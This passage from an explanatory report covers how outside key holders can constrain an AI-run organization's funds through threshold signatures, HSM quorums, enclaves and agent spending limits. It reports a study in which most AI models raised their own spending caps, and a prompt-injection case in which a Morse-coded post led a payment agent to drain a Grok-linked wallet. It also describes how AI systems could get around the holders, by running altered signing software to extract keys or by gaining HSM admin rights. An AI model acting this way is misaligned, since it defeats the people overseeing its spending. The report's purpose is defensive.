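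1. Each signer picks a random number, and the sum of these numbers, u, serves as k⁻¹. Nobody has to invert a shared nonce, because the group starts from the inverse.
2. The signers also pick random parts of a mask, γ. They jointly compute the product u·γ and reveal it. This doesn't reveal u, since γ is random and secret.
3. They need R = u⁻¹·G. They compute γ·G from their separate parts and divide it by the revealed product, which leaves u⁻¹·G.
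4. They jointly compute parts of the product u·x, without revealing it.
5. Each signer multiplies its part of u by m and its part of u·x by r, and adds the two. The total over all signers is u·(m + r·x), which is s.

For example, if u = 3 and γ = 5, the revealed product is 15. Working modulo 17, dividing 5 by 15 gives 6, which is the inverse of 3 because 3 × 6 = 18 ≡ 1.

Steps 2 and 4 still require pairs of signers to multiply secret numbers. GG18 does this with Paillier encryption, which allows some arithmetic on encrypted numbers. *Threshold ECDSA with an Offline Recovery Party* (2020) states that multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the numbers inside, and raising an encrypted number to a power multiplies the number inside by that power.

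Suppose one signer has 3 and another has 5. The first sends its 3 in encrypted form. The second multiplies it by 5 without decrypting it, adds a random 6, and sends back an encrypted 21. The first signer decrypts this and keeps 21, or 4. The second keeps −6, or 11. The two results add up to 15, the product, and each signer now has one part of it. (Real masks are much larger, so the decrypted number doesn't give away the other signer's secret.)

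Paillier encryption and ECDSA both use arithmetic that wraps around to zero, but at different numbers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) explains that Paillier's number must be large enough that the calculations don't wrap around at the wrong point. A dishonest signer could also send malformed numbers and learn something from the replies, so signers attach zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a number has the right form without revealing it.

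GG20 revised GG18, and a later protocol, CGGMP21, adds more proofs so that the group can identify a signer who cheats. The signers can also complete three of the four rounds of messages before anyone knows which payment they will sign. An updated version, CGGMP24, needs less computation. For three signers, Reis and Santos estimate that the heaviest arithmetic in those early rounds takes 1.33 seconds instead of 1.66.

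The DKLs protocols, named after Doerner, Kondi, Lee and shelat, multiply secrets using oblivious transfer instead of Paillier encryption. In oblivious transfer, a sender offers two values and a receiver takes one, without the sender learning which one was taken or the receiver learning the other. In a basic version of the multiplication, the receiver goes through its secret one binary digit at a time. For each digit, the sender's first value is a random number, and its second is that number plus the sender's secret times the digit's place value. The receiver takes the first value if the digit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The sum of the values the receiver takes, minus the sum of the sender's random numbers, is the product of the two secrets.

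*Threshold ECDSA in Three Rounds* (Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, 2023) uses multiplications of this kind in a three-round protocol called DKLs23, and proves it secure even when most of the signers are dishonest. The protocol multiplies both the nonce k and the private key x by a random number φ, as HashCloak's *(t, n) case from Doerner et al. (2023)* explains. The signature is then (m·φ + r·x·φ) / (k·φ), and φ cancels out.

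In DKLs23, the amount of data each signer sends grows with the number of signers. *Three-Round (Robust) Threshold ECDSA from Threshold CL Encryption* (Jiang, Tang and Xue, 2026) keeps that amount constant, also in three rounds. The difference hardly matters for a vault with five holders, and speed is rarely the problem when one holder is a law firm that takes an hour to read a payment request. The protocol's complexity matters more, because a programmer can make a mistake in implementing each extra proof.

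### BitForge and TSSHOCK

In 2023 two groups of researchers showed that in many wallets, one corrupt holder could obtain the entire private key.

Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2023) describe four attacks in *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets* that let a single dishonest party extract the key during signing. Their employer, the custody technology firm Fireblocks, named the flaws BitForge and counted more than 15 affected wallet providers, blockchains and open-source projects. The GG18 and GG20 protocols lacked a necessary zero-knowledge proof, so even software that followed them exactly was vulnerable. Other wallets were vulnerable because they handled failed signatures differently from the published version of an older protocol.

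Coinbase and Zengo fixed their wallets, and Fireblocks reported that the flawed academic papers had also been revised. Zengo's technology chief said that no user funds were affected. Fireblocks had a commercial reason to publicize the flaws, because it sells a competing product that it reported was safe. But the attacks worked on real open-source code, and its competitors thought the flaws serious enough to fix.

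The security firm Verichains (2023) found the other group of flaws, which it named TSSHOCK, in most of the implementations of GG18, GG20 and CGGMP21 that it examined. These flaws were the programmers' fault. Some had combined data ambiguously before hashing it, so different inputs could give the same hash. Others had shortened the proofs to make signing faster. Several of these libraries had passed security audits. In one popular library, an auditor had reported the ambiguity in 2019 but rated it minor, and the developers' first fix didn't fully work. By the time Verichains published, the maintainers of that library and several others had fixed the flaws, but at least three libraries were still vulnerable.

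Such a flaw turns a 3-of-5 rule into 1-of-5. It is a particular problem for the company vault because the company already takes part in signing. A dishonest AI-run company could exploit the flaw by running altered software on its own side, without breaking into the law firm's computers or persuading anyone there. Verichains warns that the attacks it describes leave no trace for the other holders to notice.

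The developers of tBTC, a system that holds bitcoin in wallets with a 51-of-100 rule, responded well to BitForge. According to Rancourt and Luongo's *BitForge and TSShock*, they stopped routine signing and the creation of new wallets within days of learning about it. They added the missing proofs from CGGMP21, hired an outside firm to review the work, and spent a week testing 400 existing encryption keys for the weakness, finding none affected. When Verichains later reported TSSHOCK to them, their patch already covered it. They recommend CGGMP21 to anyone who needs threshold ECDSA, and planned to switch to Schnorr signatures themselves.

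Protocols without Paillier encryption can also be vulnerable. Fordefi's *Devious Transfer* reports flaws in libraries that implement oblivious transfer, two of which allowed an attacker to extract a key.

Someone may have extracted an old key before the software was fixed, so Verichains advises users to create new keys and move their assets after installing the fix.

### Refreshing shares and removing a holder

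A thief could steal shares one at a time over several years. In 1995 Amir Herzberg and colleagues proposed a defence called proactive secret sharing, in which the holders regularly replace all their shares without changing the key.

To do this, they jointly generate a random curve whose secret is zero and add it to the old one. Suppose the random curve is x + x², with the points 2, 6, 12, 20 and 30. The old shares were 12, 4, 0, 0 and 4, so the new ones are 14, 10, 12, 3 and 0. The first three still give the same key, because 3·14 − 3·10 + 12 = 24 = 7. But shares from before and after the refresh can't be combined to recover the key. A thief who stole share 1 before the refresh and shares 2 and 3 after it would compute 3·12 − 3·10 + 12 = 18 = 1 instead of 7.

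If the parties refresh their shares regularly, a thief has to steal three shares between one refresh and the next. Porechna counts this as an advantage over multisignature wallets, where a stolen key stays useful until the owners publicly replace it.

But a refresh works only if the holders delete their old shares. The old shares 12, 4 and 0 still give 7, and the public key hasn't changed, so the blockchain will accept a signature that three people make with them. If t former holders keep old shares from the same period, they can still sign, no matter how often the current holders refresh theirs.

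This matters whenever the group replaces a holder. Suppose the group replaces the law firm with another firm and gives everyone new shares. If the company kept its two old shares and the old law firm kept its one, together they can still empty the vault without the consent of the new firm or the other two outsiders. Likewise, if the group raises the threshold by creating new shares under a 4-of-5 rule, any three old shares still work. Nobody can prove that every copy of a share has been deleted, especially in an organization whose computers make automatic backups.

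The only sure way to revoke old shares is to create a new key and move the assets to its address. As with a Bitcoin multisignature wallet, any later payments to the old address stay exposed. The group also has to transfer any administrator rights that the old address holds. A Safe avoids these problems because its owners can remove a key holder without changing the address.

### Quantum computers and NIST's threshold call

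A large enough quantum computer could work out a private key from its public key. A threshold would then give no protection, because the attacker wouldn't need anyone's share. Connolly and colleagues state that FROST doesn't protect against this, and neither does threshold ECDSA.

NIST has standardized signature schemes meant to resist quantum computers, but they are harder to divide among several signers. One of them, ML-DSA, relies on lattices, a kind of geometric grid, and needs its secret values to stay small. Shamir's multipliers can turn small numbers into large ones. One scheme designed to work around this, Mithril, uses short shares. PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* announced it for a NIST workshop. Hash-based signatures are even harder to divide because they have no convenient sums for the holders to split. According to Porechna, the signers would have to compute the hash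 function itself jointly, which takes too much computation to be practical.

NIST is now collecting many kinds of threshold schemes. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) ask teams for a specification, working code, test results and a proof that the scheme withstands parties who actively cheat. For the standard signature types, the joint signature must pass the same check as an ordinary one. The call also covers ECDSA and Schnorr-type signatures, although NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035 unless they are combined with quantum-resistant ones.

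The call is meant to build up public reference material, so it won't immediately produce a standard. By November 2026, NIST had gathered 60 preliminary proposals in three rounds. They include FROST, the DKLs protocols, at least three threshold versions of ML-DSA, and schemes for hash-based signatures and for Falcon, which is lattice-based like ML-DSA. Full submissions were due on 19 October 2026, but NIST has postponed the deadline and has not confirmed a new one. Buyers can't yet ask for a threshold product that NIST has evaluated through this process.

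Porechna's proposal, from July 2026, avoids the difficulty by having each approving holder sign the payment with its own ordinary key, which can be quantum-resistant, instead of dividing one signature among the holders. The holders also have Shamir shares of two secret numbers, a and b, that they use for only one payment. From these shares they jointly produce a "seal", a·h + b, where h is a hash that identifies the payment. A program that guards the assets checks both the signatures and the seal before releasing anything.

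A thief who steals three signing keys can't pay out the reserves, because the seal also requires the holders' other secrets. The exception is a payment slot in which those holders have already approved something, since approving reveals their shares for that slot. To change signature schemes, the holders only need to replace their ordinary keys.

The main drawback is that the seal isn't a signature, so the method works only where a program or device can check the seal. It can't directly protect a plain Bitcoin or Ethereum account. It also needs a new set of shared numbers for every payment. Porechna, who works at EternaX Labs, has published demonstration code but leaves open which existing protocol should generate the shares. The paper also acknowledges that bribing or coercing t holders defeats this design, as it does multisignature wallets and threshold signatures.

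### Multisignature or threshold signing?

Threshold signing is more private than a multisignature and usually cheaper on the blockchain. Doerner, Kondi and colleagues point out in *Secure Two-party Threshold ECDSA from ECDSA Assumptions* that a multisignature uses more data because it needs a separate signature from every signer.

This privacy is a disadvantage when outsiders want to check on an organization. An ordinary threshold signature looks the same whether five independent parties share the key or one AI system has all of it. A holder who took part in generating the key can confirm the threshold from the commitments the others published, but a creditor or regulator can't read it from the blockchain. A multisignature wallet is the better starting point for an AI-run organization whose outside holders need to be able to prove their role, provided the blockchain supports one. The two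 methods can also be combined, for example if the law firm divides its own multisignature key among its partners.

| | Multisignature wallet | Threshold signing |
|---|---|---|
| What each holder has | A complete private key | A share of one private key |
| What enforces the threshold | Rules that the blockchain checks | The mathematics of the shares |
| What the blockchain receives | Several signatures, or proof of several approvals | One ordinary signature |
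| Can the public see the threshold? | Usually, though Bitcoin can hide it until the first payment or longer | No |
| Can the public see who approved? | Usually, by key | No, unless the group uses an accountable scheme |
| Effect of one stolen key or share | It counts as one approval until the owners remove the key or move the assets | It becomes useless after a refresh, if fewer than t shares from that period have leaked |
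| Removing a holder | Safe: one transaction. Bitcoin: move the coins | Create a new key and move the assets |
| Where it works | Blockchains with suitable scripts or smart contracts | Any blockchain whose signature scheme has a threshold version |
| Typical technical failure | A flawed contract or module bypasses the quorum | A flawed protocol or library lets one holder extract the key |

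## What do hardware security modules protect, and what do they leave to trust?

Anyone who breaks into an ordinary server can copy a private key or key share stored there and use it later from anywhere. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that keeps keys inside and signs only on authorized request. This makes a key very hard to copy, but whether the HSM also prevents misuse of the key depends on how its administrators set it up.

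### Inside the device

An HSM generates a key from its own source of random numbers, so the key never has to exist on another computer. To approve a payment from the company vault, the custody firm's server sends the HSM a hash of the payment and proof, such as a password or smart card, that the request comes from a permitted user. The HSM checks that this user may sign with this key, calculates the signature internally and returns only the signature. Many models also erase their keys if sensors detect someone opening the case.

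BlockSec's *Key Management & Operational Security for Crypto Payments* (2026), a guide from a security firm, describes the keys in a hardware security module (HSM) as physically unable to leave the device. That is true of some setups, but a key stored in only one device is lost if that device is destroyed. Many owners therefore let the HSM export an encrypted copy, which is useless without a second key. Anyone who obtains both the copy and the second key can load the private key into another device, so the backups need at least as much protection as the HSM.

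Buyers often judge an HSM by its certificate under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for products that handle keys. Independent laboratories test each product, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart issue the certificates. The standard covers areas including user authentication, software, physical security and self-tests, and grades products on four levels. According to Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from a certification consultancy, Level 1 requires little more than an approved algorithm and production-grade components. Level 2 adds logins for different roles and visible evidence of tampering, and Level 3 adds logins for individual users and a response to tampering. Level 4 also covers attacks that use extreme temperatures or voltages.

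A software library with no physical protection can get a Level 1 certificate, so the level matters more than the name of the standard, though the version matters too. *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, by the HSM maker Entrust, explains that devices with historical certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 may stay in use in existing systems, but that buyers should plan new systems around the current standard. At any level, the laboratory tests the product, not the customer's installation, so it doesn't check who holds the administrator cards or which programs can request a signature.

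### Which actions need a quorum?

An HSM can require a quorum to change its settings, to start a signing session, or to make each signature. Many deployments require one only for changing settings, because a server that pays bills automatically can't wait for people to present their cards.

The owner of an Entrust nShield device creates a set of administrator smart cards and chooses how many must be present to change the configuration or authorize a recovery. But as Entrust's *Access Control* explains, the weakest level of key protection lets any application on the host, the server that uses the HSM, load a key and sign with it. Suppose a company's payment server uses a key protected this way, and the HSM has five administrator cards with a quorum of three. No single person can reconfigure the HSM, but the server can still sign a thousand payments overnight without any of the cards.

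Entrust also offers operator cards, which protect particular keys. With a standard set, according to Entrust's *Managing card sets and softcards*, a key works only while the last card needed for the quorum stays in its slot. Three people might insert their cards in turn, and the server could then sign any number of payments until someone removes the third card. They have approved the whole session and may never see the payments made during it.

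AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out HSMs. Its *quorum* page describes a quorum for administrative tasks such as creating users, changing passwords and setting the quorum itself. AWS lists signing with a key as a separate service that can have its own quorum, so a customer can easily require a quorum for administrative tasks but not for signing.

The HSM maker Securosys has a design that can require approval for each signature. Securosys' *Glossary* describes approvers who sign each request with their own approval keys, and rules that can require a quorum from each of several groups. A company using this design could require one approval from its own staff and two from outsiders for every payment. This comes close to the protection of a multisignature wallet, except that one device counts the approvals, so the outsiders have to trust whoever configured it.

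An outsider can test whether signing requires a quorum by removing every card, withholding every approval and asking the server to sign something harmless. If a signature comes back, the quorum protects only the module's settings.

### ICANN's key ceremony

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, publishes detailed records of how it uses its most important key. The naming system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures protect the answers against forgery. The chain of signatures starts with the root key signing key, which an ICANN affiliate called PTI keeps in HSMs at two sites, in California and Virginia. PTI also runs ICANN's IANA function, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that people usually gather four times a year to use the key. They sign the working keys that another company, Verisign, will use to sign the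 root zone, the top level of the naming system, for the next three months.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) set out the steps:

1. Verisign prepares a file with the public keys for the coming quarter, a month or two ahead according to CircleID (2023). IANA's staff compute a hash of the file and confirm it with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call.
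2. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness, both staff, enter the ceremony room together. Neither has access alone.
3. One safe controller opens the safe that contains the HSM, and another opens the safe that contains the smart cards. Nobody may hold both combinations.
4. The outside key holders, called crypto officers, take their cards from deposit boxes in the second safe. Each box opens only with the officer's key and the administrator's key together.
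5. Three of the site's seven officers' cards go into the HSM, one at a time. Enough officers to make a quorum must stay in the room while the HSM is active.
6. The administrator loads Verisign's file. The signing computer checks that it follows from the previous quarter's file, or a Verisign representative known to the participants reads out the hash.
7. The HSM signs the keys. The administrator exports the result and deactivates the HSM, and the equipment and cards go back into the safes in sealed bags.

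The officers come from the wider technical community and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Seven other outsiders each hold a share of the key that decrypts the backups, and any five of them can reconstruct that key. They keep their shares in their own safe deposit boxes or similar storage and prove once a year that they still have them.

Outside witnesses can watch the ceremony, which is also broadcast live. For the ceremony on 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* provides the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, logs from the HSM and the signing computer, and a copy of that computer's operating system with its hash. *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, the record for August, includes a certificate that critical parts of two retired HSMs were destroyed. The certificate is useful evidence about those two devices, but no certificate can show that nobody copied the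 keys elsewhere.

Replacing the root key takes years, because computers around the world must be updated to trust the new one. PTI generated the current key in April 2024, and it took over on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that the changeover went as planned, although some systems may have been affected. It also reports that PTI will revoke the old key in January 2027. At the November ceremony, the participants also signed alternative sets of keys in case they had to reverse the change.

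### How much do the outside officers add?

PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to access and use the HSM: the administrator, the witness, two safe controllers and three crypto officers. PTI chose these numbers so that the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million, assuming 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest.

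The officers provide only part of that protection. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. If two people are available for each of the other four posts, the chance that every post has at least one dishonest person is about 1 in 11,000. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 1 in 3 million.

This calculation treats each person's dishonesty as independent. PTI appoints the people in those four posts, so if it told them all to cooperate, only the officers would be left to stop them and the chance would rise back to 0.38%. An AI-run organization that copied the ceremony would have the same problem with the posts it filled itself.

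The officers' cards also stay in PTI's building. If an officer's key is unavailable, the 2022 procedure allows staff to force the deposit box open in front of a witness. This emergency procedure is sensible, but it makes the outsiders' control depend partly on PTI's staff following the rules, and on the cameras and sealed bags that would reveal a breach. In the company vault, the law firm should keep its card at its own office.

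The ceremony works well partly because the participants know what to expect. They sign one kind of file four times a year, and they can check it against Verisign's hash. The 2022 procedure calls for at least nine people at a signing, and the November ceremony was scheduled to last four and a half hours. A company can't hold a ceremony like this for every supplier's invoice, but it could hold one to move its reserves or change the rules in its HSMs.

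### Hardware wallets and two failures in 2026

A hardware wallet is a small device that does a similar job for one person. It keeps the key away from the owner's computer and signs when the owner presses a button. Unlike most HSMs, most hardware wallets have a screen that shows the payment, but the screen helps only if what it shows is accurate and complete. Most also give the owner a seed phrase, usually 12 or 24 words, from which software can regenerate every key in the wallet. Anyone who learns the phrase can take the money without the device.

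In July 2026 thieves began emptying wallets whose owners had created their keys on Coldcard devices, made by the Canadian firm Coinkite. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack*, traces the thefts to a 2021 software update that made the seed phrases predictable. The attackers could generate likely phrases on their own computers and check which ones controlled money. In the first wave they emptied 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes. By 3 August they had taken about 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million, from more than 5,200 addresses.

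The attackers guessed the keys, so the owners would have lost their money even if the devices had kept every key secret. An owner can't easily spot a predictable seed phrase, because it looks as random as any other. Fixing the software doesn't change existing keys, so Coinkite urged people who had generated a seed phrase on a Coldcard to move their funds. In a 3-of-5 wallet with one predictable key, a thief who guessed it would have had only one of the three approvals needed.

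The second failure, which came to light in October, involved devices from Ledger, a large manufacturer of hardware wallets. White reports in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* that thieves took an estimated $86 million to $93 million from more than 300 wallets. Ledger said that the affected devices appeared to come from CryptoBilis, a reseller in Southeast Asia, and that at least one contained an unauthorized implant. Independent researchers opened several devices and found an added chip and antenna that captured seed phrases and sent them over a mobile network.

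The original chip was still there, so checking that chip alone might not have revealed anything. Under IANA's procedure for new HSMs, staff check where a device has been by comparing its serial number and the number on its sealed bag with information the manufacturer sends separately. This would make it harder for a reseller to open and repackage a device, but it can't detect tampering at the factory.

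### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated area of an ordinary processor. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, which is meant to stop even the server's administrator from reading a key inside. An enclave can run almost any program, including threshold signing. BlockSec cites Fireblocks as an example, which spreads key shares across enclaves in several clouds. However, BlockSec ranks enclaves below HSMs for physical protection.

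Enclaves also offer remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what code holds a key:

1. The outsider sends the enclave a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. The processor hashes the program in the enclave. It then signs a report containing that hash, the random number and the enclave's public key, using an attestation key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
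3. The outsider checks the certificate and compares the program's hash with one computed from the published source code.

If everything matches, the outsider has good evidence that a genuine processor is running that program, and that the program holds the matching private key. The program might, for example, require three approvals and a two-day delay for each payment. If the company changed that rule, the hash would change too. Some HSMs can also attest to how they created a key, but an enclave's report can cover the whole approval rule. (Dishonest key holders could use the same technology to sell their signing power.)

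The hash identifies the program but doesn't show whether it is sound, so someone competent still has to read the code. The report also can't be trusted if someone has stolen the attestation key.

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could steal its attestation key, which lets an attacker make an ordinary program appear to be running in a genuine enclave. WireTap, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the key from a server with Intel's SGX enclaves. Later that year, TEE.fail did the same on newer Intel machines and also defeated AMD's equivalent, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Battering RAM bypassed the memory protection of Intel and AMD servers with a device that cost about $50. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

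These attacks are especially relevant when the company under supervision owns the servers. Its AI systems can't attach equipment themselves, but they might be able to instruct a technician to do it. The outsiders would be better off with enclaves in a building the company doesn't control. A standard attestation report doesn't include the location, so they would have to confirm it some other way.

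| | HSM | Hardware wallet | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a signature | A request from a permitted user or program, plus a quorum if the rules require one | A person pressing a button | Whatever the program requires |
| Physical protection | Strong in models certified at Level 3 or 4 | Varies by model | Weak against someone with access to the server |
| Can it sign many payments unattended? | Yes, unless each signature needs approval | Usually not | Yes, within the program's rules |
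| How an outsider can check the rules | Audit the configuration, and use attestation where available | Inspect the device and its settings | Remote attestation and a review of the code |

### Who sets the rules?

A valid signature from a hardware security module is evidence that someone used the key in a way the device's rules allowed, but not that the company's owners wanted the transfer. If the rule is to sign whatever the payment server sends, an intruder who hijacks that server can get fraudulent payments signed without extracting the key.

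In an AI-run organization, AI systems would probably run the payment server, and they might also administer the HSM, since server administration is an obvious job to automate. Administrators can often create users and reset passwords. If the AI systems have enough administrator logins to meet the quorum, they may be able to create the approvers they need or take over existing accounts. Smart cards make this harder because someone has to insert them physically, but an employee might do so on instructions from the same AI systems.

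The vault is safest if each outside holder runs its own HSM, on its own premises and with its own administrators. The company can then change the rules only for its own two keys, which are too few to meet the threshold. No one could tell from the blockchain if all five keys were instead in one HSM that the company administered.

Parties that have to share one HSM, for instance because of the cost, need a quorum for each signature and should divide the administrator cards as carefully as the keys. A company that holds two of five cards under a 3-of-5 rule needs only one outsider's help to change the HSM's settings, just as it would with the settings of a Safe.

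## How much can an AI-run organization move without the other key holders?

Multi-party key control protects only the assets held under it. An AI-run company also has to pay for data, computing and supplies, perhaps thousands of times a day, and outside key holders can't review every payment. The company will probably let its AI systems spend some money on their own. How much they can move without the outside key holders then depends on their spending limit, who can raise it, and how much of the company's wealth is never put under multi-party control.

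### Four ways to give an agent signing power

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a wallet. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) reviews 317 studies, systems and standards and sorts them by how much authority the agent has.

In the most cautious arrangement that still involves payments, the agent only proposes transactions. It drafts one, simulates it on a copy of the blockchain, and shows the result to a person, who signs or refuses. Ledger, the hardware wallet maker, released tools of this kind in June 2026. The agent can't move anything alone, but it chooses what to propose.

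An agent can also sign by itself within limits, using a session key. This is a temporary key that a smart-contract wallet accepts only under certain conditions. A wallet module usually checks those conditions. Suppose the company's purchasing agent has a session key that can pay twelve approved suppliers up to $10,000 a day in total until the end of the month. If the agent tries to pay any other supplier, the wallet rejects the payment even though the signature is valid. A thief who takes over the agent faces the same limits, and the wallet's owners can cancel the session key without moving any money.

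The conditions have to be specific. Alqithami warns that a list of approved contracts may be too loose if the agent can use every function in them, because one function might give someone a lasting permission to withdraw tokens.

A third option is to divide a key into shares for the agent, the user's device and a policy service. Before signing, the service uses a program called a policy engine to check each proposed transaction against a set of rules. These rules can be more flexible than those of a session key. For example, the engine might hold back a payment that is unusually large for that agent.

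Under a 2-of-3 rule, the user and the agent can sign without the policy service. Alqithami points out that a policy signer is only advisory if its signature is optional. If its signature is mandatory, it can veto any payment, but nobody can make a payment while it is offline.

Products with the same threshold can give very different protection. The vendor AgentWallex describes a 2-of-3 design in which the agent has one share, the vendor's infrastructure another, and a policy engine the third. The agent and the infrastructure can sign together, so the policy engine can stop a payment only if the infrastructure is set to wait for the engine's approval. If the vendor runs both the infrastructure and the engine, it can also make payments without the agent.

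Another vendor, Vultisig, sells a "fast vault" in which the agent holds one key share and the vendor's server holds another. The server signs any request that includes the right password. In *The Custody Wars Are Over. Everyone Lost* (2026), Vultisig acknowledges that an agent with its share and the password can act alone, and recommends the fast vault only for limited everyday spending.

Finally, the agent can have broad authority to sign without anyone approving individual payments. The key may still be in an HSM or an enclave, and a policy engine may still block some transactions. Alqithami considers a kill switch essential here, so that someone can stop all signing at once.

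A company could also split the work among several agents, with one proposing payments, others checking them and another carrying them out. This may catch mistakes. But if the company runs all the agents, they count as one party, so their approval doesn't show that an outsider agreed.

### Who can change the limits?

A spending limit doesn't restrain an agent that can raise it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of ten AI models raised their own spending cap in at least one test run.

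Breckenridge and colleagues also prove that if an agent might control the user's computer, a payment service can't be sure a human approved something without a trusted device, or an equivalent, that the agent can't reach. The device must be able to prove that it generated its own key, since the agent could otherwise present a key of its own. Outside holders should therefore approve a higher limit on their own devices, not through an email account or approval page that the company's AI systems can use.

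Who can change the limit depends on the arrangement:

- If the agent only proposes, there may be no limit to change. The question is who can replace the person or device that signs.
- With a session key, the wallet's owners set the limits. If the wallet is a Safe with the vault's 3-of-5 rule, the company needs one outsider's signature to raise them. If the company is the only owner, it needs none.
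- With a policy service, anyone with enough administrator access can rewrite the rules, possibly without leaving any trace on the blockchain.
- If the agent signs alone and the company runs the policy engine, the company can change the limit whenever it likes.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, requires human authorization for any change that broadens an agent's permissions. In an AI-run organization, the person who authorizes the change should be an outsider, because an employee might follow the AI system's instructions. Outsiders should also have to approve new payees and additional session keys, because these let the agent do more even if the daily limit stays the same.

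Adding a strict policy in AESP doesn't necessarily tighten control either, because a transaction goes ahead if any one of the agent's policies permits it. The Stellar account with a strict and a loose rule works the same way.

Gong (2026) recommends in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that hard limits sit as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still work when the agent's other software misbehaves. Judgments that are harder to write as fixed rules, such as whether a supplier is suitable, can be made elsewhere. Keeping limits close to the wallet also helps the outside key holders, who can read limits in a smart contract themselves but have to take the company's word for rules on its servers.

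### The Grok wallet and the Lobstar Wilde donation

In May 2026, a post on the social network X led an AI payment agent to send tokens worth up to $200,000 out of a wallet linked to Grok, an AI chatbot that replies to posts on X. Bankr, a separate service that makes crypto payments that users request in posts, had created the wallet automatically, as it does for every X account that interacts with it.

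CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the events from other posts, because the attacker's original message, written in Morse code, had been deleted. Grok reportedly decoded the message in a public reply that read as a payment request to Bankr, and Bankr sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker. CryptoSlate puts their value at $155,000 to $200,000, close to the estimate in the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr's developer said 80% of the funds had been returned.

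Bankr treated whatever Grok's account posted as an instruction from the wallet's owner, so the funds could be taken without stealing a private key. Dividing the key wouldn't have helped if the holders of the other shares also signed automatically. CryptoSlate lists approved payees, spending limits and human confirmation as controls that would have changed the outcome. A limit of $10,000 a day, for example, would have cut the first day's loss by about 95%.

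According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker also sent the wallet a membership token before the theft, which activated its full transfer powers. A stranger could therefore expand the agent's authority by sending it a token. An earlier version of Bankr had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left that protection out when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stronger one.

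An agent can also lose money without an attacker. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) describes a trading agent, Lobstar Wilde, that misread a social media user's request for a small donation and sent its entire holding of one token, worth $441,000. A limit would have reduced this loss too, because it applies regardless of the agent's reason for paying.

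### Does human approval defeat autonomy?

Vultisig argues that Ledger's approach, in which a person approves every transfer on a hardware device, is incompatible with real autonomy. For example, if a program that competes to close out risky loans for a reward has to wait for a person, a competitor will close them out first. Vultisig sells an alternative, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, similarly cautions that the delays from multisignature schemes and hardware security modules may not suit high-frequency operations.

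Whether this matters depends on the payment. Suppose the AI-run company makes these payments in a month, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each:

| Type of payment | Number | Average amount | Total | Time to review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and computing | 30,000 | $2 | $60,000 | 2,500 hours |
| Supplier invoices | 400 | $5,000 | $2 million | 33 hours |
| Transfers from reserves | 2 | $5 million | $10 million | 10 minutes |

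Reviewing only the two transfers from reserves covers 83% of the money. A reviewer could spend a whole day on each, and the company would hardly notice the delay. Adding the supplier invoices raises coverage to 99.5% for about 33 more hours of work, and most suppliers can wait a day. Also reviewing the small payments would take about sixteen more full-time people to protect the last 0.5%.

Requiring a human signature on every transfer is impractical for this company, but Vultisig's objection hardly applies to the payments that move most of the money. It accepts manual approval for treasuries and high-value payments.

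In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) suggests a similar division for individuals. An AI system could spend up to $100 a day without confirmation. Riskier actions would need approval from both the human and the AI, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

Trading is harder, because a trade can be both large and urgent. One solution is to limit what the agent can lose instead of what it can trade. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) defines the unexplained loss L as the fall in the wallet's total value, leaving out payments to approved payees. If V is the value of the assets that the agent trades away, the wallet accepts a transaction only when

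L ≤ s·V + f

where s is a percentage and f is a small fixed amount. Suppose s is 1% and f is $1. If the agent sells $1,000 worth of one token and gets $990 worth of another, it loses $10. The limit is $11, so the trade goes through.

A hundred trades like this would lose $1,000, perhaps to an accomplice on the other side. The design therefore also sets a loss budget for the whole session and rejects any trade that would exceed it. With a budget of $200, the agent could make only twenty of these trades. This wouldn't stop the agent from buying a token that later becomes worthless, so the outside holders should also approve the list of tokens it may buy.

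### Small transfers add up

A limit of $10,000 a day allows $3.65 million in spending a year. If the company has fifty agents and each has its own wallet with that limit, together they can spend $500,000 a day. If these wallets draw on a $20 million vault through a module, they could empty it in 40 days without breaking the rules.

The limit has to apply to all the agents together. If the outside holders are willing to lose at most $100,000 a day, the fifty agents should share that limit, and creating a fifty-first wallet shouldn't raise it. On one blockchain, a single contract can make all the payments and track the total. If the company uses several blockchains, the holders can divide the limit among them, for instance $60,000 a day on one and $40,000 on another.

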